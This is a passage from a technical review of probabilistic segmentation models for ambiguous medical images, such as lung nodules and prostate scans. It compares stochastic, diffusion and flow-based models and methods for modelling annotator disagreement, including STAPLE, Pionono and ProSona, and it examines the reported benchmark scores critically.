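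All information from the scan reaches the mask through random draws, which removes the shortcut that lets a Probabilistic U-Net make masks without using its latent variable. A level's prior could still match its posterior while the level contributes nothing to the mask. To prevent this, Baumgartner and colleagues compared the output at every resolution with the annotator's mask during training, a technique called deep supervision. They also had to weight the KL terms by hand because the levels differ so much in size.

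With 100 samples per image, PHiSeg lowered GED² on LIDC-IDRI by 6%, from 0.239 to 0.225. On prostate scans from 68 patients, each with masks from six annotators, it lowered GED² by 35%, from 0.132 to 0.086. The larger reduction makes sense if the prostate annotators disagreed mainly about edges, where local latent variables should help most. PHiSeg's uncertainty maps also predicted the location of errors better on both datasets. With only one latent level, PHiSeg did worse than the Probabilistic U-Net.

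### A Gaussian over the activations

Stochastic Segmentation Networks (SSNs), from Monteiro and colleagues, have no latent variable in the usual sense and no posterior network. They put the randomness directly on the activations, which most papers call logits. An ordinary U-Net outputs one activation map per class. An SSN outputs a Gaussian distribution over all the activations η together:

η ~ N(μ(X), Σ(X)), with Σ = PPᵀ + D

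The mean μ resembles an ordinary U-Net's output, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the activations vary together. A crop of 128 by 128 pixels with two classes has 32,768 activations, so the full matrix would have over a billion entries. The low-rank version stores a matrix P, which has R columns, and the diagonal of a matrix D, which holds independent noise for each activation. With R = 10, this comes to about 360,000 numbers.

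A draw from this distribution is

η = μ + Pa + √D b

where a is a list of R random numbers shared by the whole image and b is separate noise for each activation. Every column of P is a map showing which activations rise or fall together when one of the shared numbers changes.

This model could represent the nodule that three of four radiologists outlined. Let η be the lesion activation minus the background activation, ignoring the separate noise. If μ is 2.7 at each of the nodule's pixels and one column of P is 4 there, then η = 2.7 + 4a. The pixels are labelled lesion when a is above −0.675, which happens in 75% of draws, and they all switch together because the same value of a applies to each of them. A second column could control another nodule independently, and a third could widen or tighten a lesion's outline.

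The rank therefore limits how many independent ways the masks can vary, and a small rank is enough when annotators differ in only a few ways. The differences among four annotators' masks of the same scan span at most three directions. Monteiro and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 20 on brain tumours and found that raising the rank above 1 had no clear effect on the scores, although higher ranks gave more intricate samples. But each scan had only one annotator's mask, so the test could not show whether a higher rank would better match real disagreement between annotators.

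De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, argue that low rank is a serious restriction. They built artificial images whose four quadrants each contain a square, a plus, a dot or nothing, with a true covariance rank of 12. An SSN of rank 2 sometimes drew shapes that don't exist in the data. A full-rank SSN also did worse than their own model, so the rank was not the only problem. A Gaussian cannot represent every set of alternatives. For example, if exactly one of three separate spots is the lesion, no μ and P can reproduce this. Each pixel is lesion on one side of a flat boundary in the space of a, and three such regions cannot fill the space without overlapping. Raising the rank isn't an easy remedy either, because on LIDC-IDRI a moderate increase made their SSNs return almost the same mask every time.

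Training an SSN is simpler than training a Probabilistic U-Net in one respect. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's mask, averaged over M draws (20 in the lung experiments):

loss = −log [ (1/M) Σₘ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ]

The loss has no KL term, so there is no β to choose. It averages over the draws before taking the logarithm, so one draw that matches the mask well can keep the loss low even if the others do not, and training does not push the model toward a single average mask. Training can still be unstable. In the 21-pixel test, the ideal covariance was infinite, and Monteiro and colleagues had to train the mean first and stop training before the numbers overflowed.

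Their comparison on LIDC-IDRI is the most useful for choosing among these models, because they trained all of them on the same split with the same basic settings and drew 100 samples per test image. They trained each model twice, once with all four masks per image and once with a single mask, and scored both versions against all four.

| Model | GED², four masks | Sample diversity, four masks | GED², one mask | Sample diversity, one mask |
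|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 0.607 | 0 | 0.698 | 0 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.252 | 0.469 | 0.516 | 0.290 |
| PHiSeg | 0.224 | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.215 |
| SSN, rank 10 | 0.225 | 0.609 | 0.365 | 0.399 |

With four masks, PHiSeg and the SSN tied on GED², but the SSN's samples varied far too much compared with the annotators' masks, which had a diversity of 0.399. The GED² formula implies that an average SSN sample was about 0.06 further from an annotator's mask than an average PHiSeg sample, but the SSN's extra diversity offset this in the score.

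With one mask per image, the SSN has a clear lead, and its samples are exactly as diverse as the annotators' masks. The single masks still contained disagreement because they came from many different radiologists. The size of the lead is uncertain, though. For PHiSeg trained on single masks, Baumgartner and colleagues reported 0.323, while Monteiro and colleagues reported 0.456 using Baumgartner's code and settings. This difference is larger than the gap between the SSN and PHiSeg.

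Drawing extra masks from an SSN also takes little computation, because the network runs once and each mask then needs only a weighted sum of ten maps plus noise. For a 3D scan, a program can process blocks separately, join their means and covariance factors, and then sample the whole volume without visible seams. A doctor could enlarge or shrink one class in a finished sample by scaling the part of the covariance that belongs to it.

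### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from masks. During training, a program takes an annotator's mask and adds random noise to it in many small steps:

xₜ = √αₜ xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and αₜ is slightly below 1, so that the mask gradually fades. The network receives the noisy mask and the scan and learns to undo a step. To produce a new mask, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a clean mask remains. Different noise leads to a different mask.

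The random input has at least as many numbers as the mask has pixels, so no narrow latent vector blurs the detail. The numbers start out independent, but the network processes the whole image at every step and makes neighbouring pixels consistent. *Stochastic Segmentation with Conditional Categorical Diffusion Models* (2023) describes CCDM, a model that works with class labels instead of continuous values. It has 9 million parameters and produces blank masks where annotators did.

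Flow matching replaces the noisy path with a straight line. If u is random noise and y is an annotator's mask, the point at time t between 0 and 1 is

yₜ = (1 − t)u + ty

The direction along this line is y − u. The network learns to predict this direction from yₜ, t and the scan, and a program follows the predictions from noise to a mask in a series of steps.

The number of steps matters because the network can only predict an average direction. At the start, yₜ is pure noise and contains no information about which annotator's mask it should become, so the best prediction points towards the average of all the masks. A single step would end at that average, which is 0.75 across the nodule, and taking the more likely class would give the outline every time. With several steps, the noise moves the path slightly towards either the outline or the blank mask, and later predictions point towards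 that mask.

All these steps make sampling slow. *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* reports the time needed to draw 100 masks of a lung crop on one RTX 3090 graphics card. CCDM took about 1,100 seconds with 250 steps, or 11 seconds per mask. Another diffusion model, CIMD, took 420 seconds with 100 steps, and the paper's own model, ATFM, took 113 seconds with 25 steps. Each step takes about 0.04 seconds per mask in all three, so the faster models save time almost entirely by taking fewer steps.

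ATFM can take fewer steps because it starts from a draw of an SSN-like Gaussian, which already resembles a mask, and uses flow matching only to refine it. The Gaussian stage alone had a GED² of 0.230, flow matching alone had 0.176, and the two together had 0.162. But ATFM relies on an additional Dice term in its loss. Without that term, the combined model had a GED² of 0.249, worse than the Gaussian stage alone.

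The paper's main result is that ATFM's GED² was 11.5% lower than CCDM's with 100 samples, a gap of 0.021. With 16 and 32 samples, the gap was only 0.006, about 3%. Drawing more samples should lower GED² by similar amounts for models with similar diversity, so the smaller gap is the safer estimate of ATFM's advantage.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead reduced the computation in each step. In their Flow-SSN, a U-Net with 14 million parameters runs once per scan and predicts a separate Gaussian for each activation. A second network, with only 150,000 parameters, then runs at every step to move samples from these Gaussians towards coherent masks. One mask took 51 billion operations at 50 steps. The U-Net accounted for roughly 12 billion of these, so each further mask of the same scan needs about 39 billion. CCDM needed 1,830 billion operations for a mask at 250 steps, and its GED² worsened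 from 0.212 to about 0.34 when it used only 50 steps. Flow-SSN's GED² was 0.210 at 50 steps and remained competitive at ten.

The paper also describes a one-step version that uses a different kind of flow. It did worse than the many-step version on LIDC-IDRI, with a GED² of 0.240 for 16 samples. On retinal photographs in which seven ophthalmologists had outlined the optic cup, it matched the many-step version, with a GED² of 0.089 for 100 samples, and was about 200 times faster.

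The speed advantage is much better established than any difference in quality. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues took CCDM's scores from the earlier paper, and *Stochastic Segmentation with Conditional Categorical Diffusion Models* warns that researchers use different versions of the LIDC data and that comparing results across them can be misleading. Baru and colleagues, who also use a diffusion process, train on 90% of the patients, while most of the other studies use 60 to 70%. The matched IoU in *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* is 0.87, compared with 0.62 for CCDM at nearly the same GED². The one-step version has the highest matched IoU, despite its poorer GED². These high scores seem more likely to come from a difference in how the papers compute matched IoU than from a large gain in accuracy.

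*Aleatoric Uncertainty Medical Image Segmentation Estimation via Flow Matching* (2025) applies plain flow matching to the lung images and to the nasopharyngeal tumours of the MMIS collection. Its guidance setting controls how strongly the scan influences the mask. Adjusting such a setting can also change how much the samples vary, so developers should then check how often each kind of mask appears on validation scans.

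### Changing the latent distribution or the loss

Several researchers have kept the Probabilistic U-Net's single vector and changed the distribution it is drawn from. In the earlier example with four posteriors, the best single Gaussian prior put 37% of its draws in the gap between the outlines and the blank mask. A mixture of two Gaussians with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would put about 2% there.

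A normalizing flow is a more general solution. It passes a Gaussian draw u through an invertible function f, which a network learns, to produce z = f(u). The density of z is then

log q(z) = log q₀(u) − log |det ∂f/∂u|

where q₀ is the original Gaussian density and the last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around u. This can give the posterior almost any shape. With one latent number, the blank mask's posterior could occupy the top quarter of the prior's bell curve and the outline's posterior could occupy the rest. Together they would fill the prior exactly, with no gap, and the average KL penalty would be at its minimum of 0.56 nats. Ordinary Gaussian posteriors have no sharp cut-off and can't divide the space so neatly.

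Neither change makes the masks less coarse when they are coarse because all pixels share a single vector. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues list a GED² of 0.225 for cFlow, which also uses a single shared vector. This equals the published scores of PHiSeg and the SSN, but the cFlow figure comes from a different paper, so the scores may match only because of the test set used.

*PULASki* changes the loss instead. An ordinary Probabilistic U-Net trains on one annotator's mask at a time, using a cross-entropy loss that background pixels can dominate because there are so many of them. PULASki processes all M masks of a scan together. The posterior network receives each mask in turn, and the model draws one latent vector per mask and decodes it into a segmentation. The loss then measures the distance between the set of M segmentations and the set of M annotations. The KL term is unchanged.

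One of the distances it uses is the Sinkhorn divergence:

S(A, B) = OT(A, B) − ½ OT(A, A) − ½ OT(B, B)

OT (optimal transport) is the smallest total change needed to turn one set of masks into the other, approximated so that it is quick to compute. The formula has the same structure as GED². Another option, the Hausdorff divergence, is more sensitive to edges and contours. A third, which works only in 2D, compares image features from a network trained on photographs.

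The loss compares sets, so it does not require the output for a particular mask to match that mask. Reconstruction IoU is therefore a poor check on this model. As in the original model, the prior can also fail to cover the posteriors.

PULASki reports significantly better results than all its baselines on two tasks, but the data for both have limitations. The brain blood vessel task used scans of 20 people without repeated human annotations, so the researchers generated ten masks per scan by varying the settings of a vessel-detecting filter. A model trained on these masks learns how the filter's output varies with its settings. The multiple sclerosis task used masks from seven experts for each of 53 patients. The researchers left out one patient for whom two experts marked nothing, four marked a few voxels and one marked nearly the whole brain. The near-whole-brain mask was probably an annotation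 error, but leaving out this patient removes the most extreme disagreement from the test.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-Enhanced Probabilistic U-Net for Effective Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation*, reduce the size of the latent space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Their model projects the prior and posterior from six dimensions onto the top two (for lung nodules), computes the KL term and draws the sample there, and converts the result back to six numbers:

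z̃ = Uz₂ + m

Here z₂ is the two-number sample, U is a fixed matrix holding the two main directions, and m is the average.

Because z̃ depends only on the two numbers in z₂, the conversion back cannot restore information lost in the projection, although they describe it as doing so. The model is in effect a Probabilistic U-Net with a two-dimensional latent variable and an extra linear layer, which might make training easier but should not make the masks more detailed.

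The reported gains are still large. GED² on LIDC-IDRI fell from 0.180 for their Probabilistic U-Net to 0.160 with the projection and 0.120 with both the projection and the conversion back. These numbers aren't comparable with the others in this section, as the 0.180 baseline suggests. Li and colleagues put a random 20% of samples in the test set and do not mention separating them by patient, so neighbouring slices of one nodule may be in both the training and test data. They also chose the number of dimensions by its score on the test set. GED² was 0.146 with three dimensions and 0.152 with four. A comparison with different patients in the training and test sets would show whether any of the advantage remains.

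### Matching the model to the task

A developer whose samples look too smooth should first compute the reconstruction IoU. If it is low, a richer model is worth trying. If it is high, adjusting β or the loss makes sense before changing the architecture.

| Model | Fidelity to fine detail | Diversity | Cost of each extra mask | Training masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net | Low | Captures presence well, separate lesions poorly | Three 1×1 convolutions | Several per scan |
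| Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net | High | Coarse and local variation | One run of the decoder | Several per scan |
| PHiSeg | High | Coarse and local variation | A large part of the network | Several per scan |
| SSN | Limited by the rank | Too wide on LIDC-IDRI with four masks | A weighted sum of ten maps | One per scan may do, if annotators vary |
| Diffusion (CCDM, CIMD) | High | Flexible | 100 to 250 runs of the full network | Mostly tested with several |
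| Flow-SSN | High | Flexible | 10 to 50 runs of a small network | Tested with several |
| PULASki | Limited by one global vector | Trained on the whole set of masks | One 1×1 convolution | Several for every scan |
| PCA-Enhanced Probabilistic U-Net | Limited by one global vector | Two or three directions | A few 1×1 convolutions | Tested on LIDC-IDRI and cell images |

The original Probabilistic U-Net is still a sensible choice for images with one lesion each, where annotators mostly disagree about whether the lesion is present. The hierarchical version is better for scans with several lesions, or where treatment depends on the exact edge and every training scan has several masks. PHiSeg suits similar problems, and its prostate results make it attractive for organs whose borders annotators dispute. But it is large, with 63 million parameters by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' count, compared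 with 18 million for the Probabilistic U-Net.

An SSN is the easiest model to add to a working segmentation network, since it changes only the output layer and the loss. It is the strongest candidate when each scan has one mask and different annotators segmented different scans. It is also the most practical for 3D volumes and for programs that need hundreds of samples. Developers should compare the diversity of its samples with that of the annotators' masks.

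Diffusion models are worth using when the shapes are intricate, the alternative masks are too complex for a Gaussian, and the result isn't needed quickly. At 11 seconds per mask, 16 samples of one small crop take about three minutes. ATFM reduces this to about 18 seconds. ATFM also did well on a small dataset of 300 skin photographs with three masks each, where its GED² with 32 samples was 0.152, compared with 0.181 for an SSN. Flow-SSN is the better starting point if a doctor will edit masks interactively.

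PULASki is most relevant for small or thin structures that occupy a tiny share of the scan, provided that every training scan has several masks. The PCA-enhanced model suits a developer who finds that most latent dimensions are unused and wants a smaller space that is easy to plot. Training an ordinary Probabilistic U-Net with two latent dimensions is a simpler way to get such a space, and it should be the baseline for any test of the PCA-enhanced model.

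## Using the identity of each annotator

Suppose four radiologists read the same hundred scans, each with one faint nodule, and every scan ends up with three outlines and one blank mask. One radiologist may have left out every nodule, or each of the four may have left out a different quarter of them. A Probabilistic U-Net trains on randomly drawn pairs of a scan and a mask, without the radiologist's name, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In both, it should learn to leave the nodule out of 25% of its samples. The names would show which case occurred. Blank masks from a single radiologist reflect that person's habit or poor eyesight, while blank masks spread across all four suggest that radiologists in general hesitate over nodules this faint.

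Some methods use the annotators' identities to estimate a single correct mask, giving less weight to annotators who seem unreliable. Others use the identities to predict what a particular annotator would draw on a new scan.

### Majority vote and STAPLE

Majority vote gives each pixel the label that most annotators chose, regardless of who they are, so a careless annotator counts as much as a careful one. With four annotators, the developer also needs a rule for ties.

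STAPLE (*Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation*; Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) weights annotators by their estimated reliability. It describes annotator *j* by a sensitivity sⱼ, the probability that the annotator marks a true lesion pixel, and a specificity cⱼ, the probability that the annotator leaves a true background pixel unmarked. These probabilities can't be measured directly because the true mask is unknown, so STAPLE uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the true mask and estimating the annotators' reliability.

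The expectation step takes the current sensitivities and specificities as given and computes the probability Wᵢ that pixel *i* is lesion:

Wᵢ = πLᵢ / (πLᵢ + (1 − π)Bᵢ)

Here π is the prior probability that a pixel is lesion, usually the average share of pixels that the annotators marked. Lᵢ is the probability of the annotators' labels for pixel i if it is lesion, which is the product of sⱼ for each annotator who marked the pixel and 1 − sⱼ for each who did not. Bᵢ is the probability of the same labels if the pixel is background, calculated with 1 − cⱼ for each annotator who marked it and cⱼ for each who did not.

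The maximization step then treats these probabilities as if they were the true mask and re-estimates each annotator's reliability:

sⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢdᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Wᵢ

cⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − Wᵢ)(1 − dᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (1 − Wᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator *j* marked pixel *i* and 0 otherwise. The algorithm usually starts with high values such as 0.99 and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. Pixels with a probability of at least 0.5 become lesion.

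As an example, take a prior of 0.2 and three annotators with sensitivities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and specificities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8. If only the first two mark a pixel, then

πL = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.081

(1 − π)B = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0016

and the probability of lesion is 0.081 / 0.0826, or about 0.98. In the next maximization step, this pixel counts as 0.98 of a lesion pixel that the third annotator missed, so it pulls that annotator's sensitivity down.

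| Annotators who marked the pixel | Probability of lesion |
|---|---|
| First and second | 0.98 |
| First and third | 0.54 |
| First only | 0.23 |
| Third only | 0.007 |

A mark from the first annotator multiplies the odds of lesion by 18 (0.9/0.05), while a mark from the third multiplies them by only 2.5. STAPLE and majority vote would still assign the same label in every row and in the four remaining combinations. If the third annotator's specificity were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the probability in the second row would fall to 0.44, and STAPLE would assign a different label from majority vote.

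When three radiologists outline a nodule identically and a fourth leaves it blank, STAPLE can converge to a sensitivity of 1 for the first three, 0 for the fourth, and a probability of 1 for every pixel in the outline. It reaches this certainty despite the three-to-one split, and it estimates the fourth radiologist's sensitivity from a single mask.

### When STAPLE amounts to counting marks

STAPLE became a standard way of making reference masks for public datasets. *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (Van Leemput and Sabuncu, 2014) showed mathematically that it often ignores differences between annotators. Most of a scan is undisputed background, which pushes every annotator's specificity close to 1, so a mark from anyone becomes strong evidence of lesion. A pixel's label then depends on how many annotators marked it, and hardly at all on which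 ones.

They confirmed this on brain scans from 20 people, with ten structures per brain. The input masks were masks of other people's brains, warped to fit each scan, so the "annotators" were not humans. With five masks per scan, STAPLE's output was practically the same as marking every pixel that was in at least two of them. With 37 masks, a pixel had to be in only about 14% of them to be marked. Adding masks therefore moved the result towards the union of all the masks.

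One remedy is to run STAPLE only on the disputed pixels. *Label Fusion Strategy Selection* recommends this because it is faster and gives significantly better results. But it leaves less data for estimating each annotator's reliability. With five masks and only disputed pixels, STAPLE missed the best solution in 55% of Van Leemput and Sabuncu's cases, largely because a solution with lesion and background swapped fit the masks about as well. Adding a prior that annotators do better than chance fixed the swapping, but restarting from different initial values still found a better solution in 23% of the five-mask cases.

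In simulations, STAPLE did much worse than majority vote on small lesions. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested both methods with simulated annotators on artificial images with a known true mask. When the lesion covered 5% of the image, STAPLE's Dice score was 0.28, compared with 0.84 for majority vote. At 0.5% of the image, the scores were 0.05 and 0.56. The paper recommends majority vote as the default for up to ten annotators, especially on small structures.

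The size of that gap depends on how bad the simulated annotators were, and they must have been quite bad for a majority vote to reach only 0.56. But the warning is relevant to lung nodules, since a nodule of 28 pixels covers only 0.17% of a 128-by-128 crop. STAPLE also needs at least three annotators and assumes their errors are independent, which was probably not true of the LIDC-IDRI radiologists.

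### Learning each annotator's errors across scans

STAPLE normally treats each scan separately, so it can't take into account that one radiologist left out nodules on the previous fifty scans. Zhang and colleagues trained a segmentation network to learn each annotator's errors across scans. Their model has one output for the true mask and one for each annotator's errors, all from a shared U-Net that splits only at the last layer.

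At every pixel, the first output gives p, the probability that the pixel is truly lesion. The second gives a confusion matrix for each annotator, which lists the probability of each label the annotator might choose for each true class. For two classes, it contains the same information as a sensitivity s and a specificity c, so the predicted chance that the annotator marks the pixel is

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

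Unlike in STAPLE, s and c vary from pixel to pixel and depend on the scan. The network can therefore learn that an annotator finds the core of a lesion reliably but draws its edge too far inward. It can also learn from scans that have only one mask each, by comparing how different annotators label similar scans. The prediction for a new patient uses only p, not the annotators' matrices.

Training compares q with the label each annotator actually chose. Many combinations of p, s and c give the same q, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the trace of each confusion matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which for two classes is s + c:

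loss = cross-entropy(q, annotator's label) + λ(s + c)

A lower trace means a less reliable annotator, so the penalty favours explanations with more annotator error.

The table shows four ways to explain a pixel that the average annotator marks 75% of the time.

| Explanation | p | s | c | q | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pixel, perfect annotators | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| True lesion, missed one time in four | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
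| Annotators who are barely better than guessing | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Annotators who always choose the wrong label | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Because the method assumes a single truth, the intended answer is the second row, in which the pixel is lesion with certainty. The specificity of 0.5 in that row is a convention and has no effect on q, because the pixel is never background. But minimizing the penalty alone would select the last row, where lesion and background are reversed, so something else has to rule out the last two rows.

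Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalty recovers the annotators' true error rates under three conditions. Every pixel must have one true class, the model must predict each annotator's label probabilities perfectly, and, averaged over the annotators, each label must be more likely when it is correct than when it is not. For two classes, the last condition means s > 1 − c. An individual annotator can fail this condition as long as the average meets it.

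That last condition excludes the fourth row but not the third, where annotators mark 76% of lesion pixels and 74% of background pixels. The proof relies on a stronger condition, that every diagonal entry of the estimated average matrix is at least one divided by the number of classes. With two classes, s and c must both be at least 0.5, which excludes the third row and makes the second the unique minimum. Annotators therefore need to be right at least half the time on lesion and on background separately, and the estimated matrices must meet the same condition. To encourage this, Zhang and colleagues start training with matrices that describe perfect annotators, which makes a sensible solution more likely but does not guarantee one.

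### Results on simulated and real annotators

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that their method did better than the alternatives they tested. One test used 21 brain scans from five patients with multiple sclerosis. They altered the reference masks to simulate five annotators: one accurate, one who drew lesions too large, one who drew them too small, one who combined oversized outlines with small breaks, and one who always left the mask blank. They scored each model against the original masks.

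| Model | Dice, five masks per image | Dice, one mask per image |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on the majority vote | 0.478 | – |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.462 | – |
| U-Net trained on STAPLE's masks | 0.551 | 0.357 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one matrix per annotator for all pixels | 0.616 | 0.403 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without the trace penalty | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full model | 0.676 | 0.564 |

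The trace penalty, which the theorem is meant to justify, adds less than 0.02 in either column. Letting the errors vary with the scan and the pixel adds 0.06 with five masks and 0.16 with one. The penalty does make the estimated error rates more accurate, which is useful for studying the annotators themselves.

Two of the comparisons favor the method. STAPLE works by comparing masks of the same image, so its score of 0.357 with one mask per image is a weak baseline. The Probabilistic U-Net is trained to reproduce the masks of all five annotators, including the one who always leaves the mask blank, and doing this well lowers its score against the true mask. The simulated errors were also simple distortions of a known mask, which the method was designed to handle. The test has no cases where annotators disagree because the scan is unclear, as real annotators may. With only five patients, scans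 of the same person may have been in both the training and test sets.

On LIDC-IDRI, which has real annotators, the full model had a Dice score of 0.741, compared with 0.693 for STAPLE and 0.613 for the Probabilistic U-Net. With one mask per image, it scored 0.681 and STAPLE scored 0.573. But the reference masks came from Spatial STAPLE, a variant in which reliability varies across the image, so the scores measure agreement with a fusion rule and don't show that the model finds the nodules' true edges. The model does seem to learn Spatial STAPLE's output better than a U-Net trained on the same kind of masks, which scored 0.709. The four "annotators" in this dataset are also not the same people in every scan.

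Zhang and colleagues also report a better energy distance than the Probabilistic U-Net, with 1.87 against 1.97 on LIDC-IDRI and 3.14 against 3.23 on brain tumours. The brain tumour scores exceed 2, so these values are not on the same scale as the GED² scores in other papers.

In a later comparison from 2023, the method agreed less well with the reference on prostate tissue than a network trained on STAPLE's masks, but it did better than STAPLE on breast tissue. The method also predicts each annotator's labels separately for each pixel, so it can't sample a coherent mask in any annotator's style.

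### A region of latent space for each annotator

*Probabilistic Modeling of Inter- and Intra-observer Variability in Medical Image Segmentation* (Schmidt, Morales-Álvarez and Molina, 2023) introduced a model called Pionono. It makes masks much as the Probabilistic U-Net does, but draws the latent vector from a distribution that depends on the annotator instead of the scan. For each annotator, the model learns the mean and covariance of a separate eight-dimensional Gaussian. A developer can imitate a particular annotator by drawing from that annotator's Gaussian.

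Adding an annotator requires only another mean and covariance, so the model can handle many annotators. If the dataset also has consensus masks, they get their own Gaussian, as though another annotator had drawn them. The model needs no posterior network because the annotator's identity is known both during training and when producing masks.

Schmidt and colleagues describe the distance between two Gaussians as variation between annotators and the width of each Gaussian as variation within one annotator. Their results give some support to the first claim. They trained Pionono on 244 images of prostate tissue from the Gleason 2019 challenge, in which six pathologists had marked areas of cancer by grade. The model's imitation of each pathologist agreed with that person's masks better than the other pathologists did on average, with one exception. The average IoU between the imitations and the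 real masks ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.36 between pathologists.

This test is easy to pass, because a good consensus mask would probably also agree with each pathologist better than a typical colleague does. A harder test would check whether the imitation of the second pathologist matches their masks better than the model's consensus mask does. The exception was the second pathologist, who often left tissue unmarked and whose Gaussian lay far from all the others.

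There is much less evidence that the width of a Gaussian measures how inconsistent a person is. No pathologist in the dataset segmented the same image twice, so there was nothing to check the widths against. The training method is also poorly suited to learning them, because it draws the vector at random from the annotator's Gaussian, without reference to the mask that the annotator drew on that image. As in a Probabilistic U-Net trained without its posterior network, this encourages one compromise mask per person instead of realistic variation. In Pionono, the KL penalty keeps the Gaussians from becoming too narrow by pulling them towards a prior with a variance of 2, which Schmidt and colleagues chose because the resulting variation looked realistic.

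The accuracy results use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On the Gleason images, Pionono's kappa with the consensus masks, which STAPLE had produced, was 0.758, compared with 0.750 for STAPLE and 0.741 for the Probabilistic U-Net. The gain over STAPLE is smaller than Pionono's standard error of 0.011.

Better evidence comes from images of breast tissue that 25 annotators marked, with reference labels that experts settled by discussion. Pionono reached a kappa of 0.711 on these images, compared with 0.689 for the method of Zhang and colleagues, 0.685 for the Probabilistic U-Net and 0.647 for STAPLE. Knowing who made each annotation seems to help when there are many annotators and the reference does not depend on one of the competing methods.

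### Choosing a style with words

*ProSona* (Elgebaly, Delopoulos and colleagues, 2025) takes a description such as "conservative mask" or "inclusive mask" instead of an annotator's name. It first trains a Probabilistic U-Net with a six-dimensional latent space. An added loss term compares the area shared by all the samples with the area shared by all the annotators, and the area covered by at least one sample with the area covered by at least one annotator. This encourages variety but doesn't determine how often each variant should appear.

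In the second stage, CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, turns the description into a vector, and a small network projects it into the latent space. The program draws ten latent vectors z₁ to z₁₀ from the scan's prior and averages them, giving more weight to those that match the description:

z = Σₖ wₖzₖ, with wₖ proportional to exp(v · zₖ / √6)

where v is the projected description. Since z is an average of the ten draws, it always lies somewhere between them. No description can bring out a blank mask if the prior never draws a vector from anywhere near the region that produces one.

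On LIDC-IDRI, ProSona had a GED of 0.120, compared with 0.150 for Pionono and 0.144 for DPersona, an earlier model that also produces one mask per annotator. But Elgebaly and colleagues defined ProSona's "annotators" by mask size, not by who drew the masks. For each of the 1,609 image slices, they sorted the four masks by area and treated the smallest as the most conservative annotator's, so the same radiologist could be "conservative" on one slice and "inclusive" on the next. The model therefore learned to produce masks from small to large, and a slider for size might have worked as well as the text.

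Their second test used prostate scans from four hospitals, with one expert's mask per slice. They generated three more masks per slice using networks that were each trained on one hospital's data. A model trained on these masks learns how the hospitals' networks differ, which may reflect differences in scanners and patients as well as local drawing habits. ProSona's advantage over DPersona was smaller in this test, with a GED of 0.146 against 0.158 and nearly identical Dice scores.

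A control that makes an outline tighter or looser doesn't reproduce any particular expert's judgement, but it could still be useful to a doctor who edits masks. Elgebaly and colleagues show one example in which the outline grows smoothly as the description changes from "small nodule only" to "include subtle regions".

### Bias and variability as two numbers

The habit of drawing too wide or too tight can also be measured directly. Warfield, Zou and Wells (2008), in *Validation of image segmentation by estimating rater bias and variance*, replaced each mask with a map of the distance from every pixel to the outline, with opposite signs inside and outside. They modelled annotator *i*'s value at pixel *j* as

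sᵢⱼ = tⱼ + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where tⱼ is the true distance, bᵢ is the annotator's bias, and εᵢⱼ is random error with a variance that also depends on the annotator. Expectation-maximization estimates all three. The estimate of the true distance is an average of the annotators' values after subtracting their biases, with more weight for consistent annotators.

In a test with ten simulated annotators, the method recovered biases of +10 and −10 almost exactly. Half the annotators had each bias, so the errors cancelled out. The method would not have detected a bias shared by all ten, so it needs a reference to find the biases themselves and not just the differences between them.

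In *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (June 2026), three researchers independently segmented 6,644 ultrasound images of the prostate, and a clinician corrected the majority vote of their masks to produce a reference. The paper's model adds each researcher's bias and random variation to the activation at every pixel, and fixes both at zero for the clinician.

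The activations come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar predictions to pixels with similar features and reports how uncertain each prediction is. If the process predicts an activation with mean m and variance v, the chance that annotator *a* marks the pixel is

p = Φ( (m + bₐ) / √(1 + v + σₐ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, bₐ is the annotator's bias and σₐ² is the annotator's variance. A positive bias makes marking more likely everywhere and so tends to widen the outline. A large variance moves every probability towards 0.5.

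| Annotator | Bias | Variance | Chance of marking a pixel that is 50–50 for the clinician (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.265 | 0.208 | 60% |
| Second researcher | −1.042 | 0.946 | 23% |
| Third researcher | 0.772 | 0.738 | 72% |

By these numbers, the second researcher draws tight outlines and the third draws generous ones. The model also gave better calibrated probabilities than Pionono. Its calibration error against the second researcher's masks was 0.040, compared with 0.049 for Pionono, while the Dice scores were 0.736 and 0.733. Part of the difference may come from the loss, since this model trains on cross-entropy as well as Dice, whereas Schmidt and colleagues trained Pionono on a Dice loss, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

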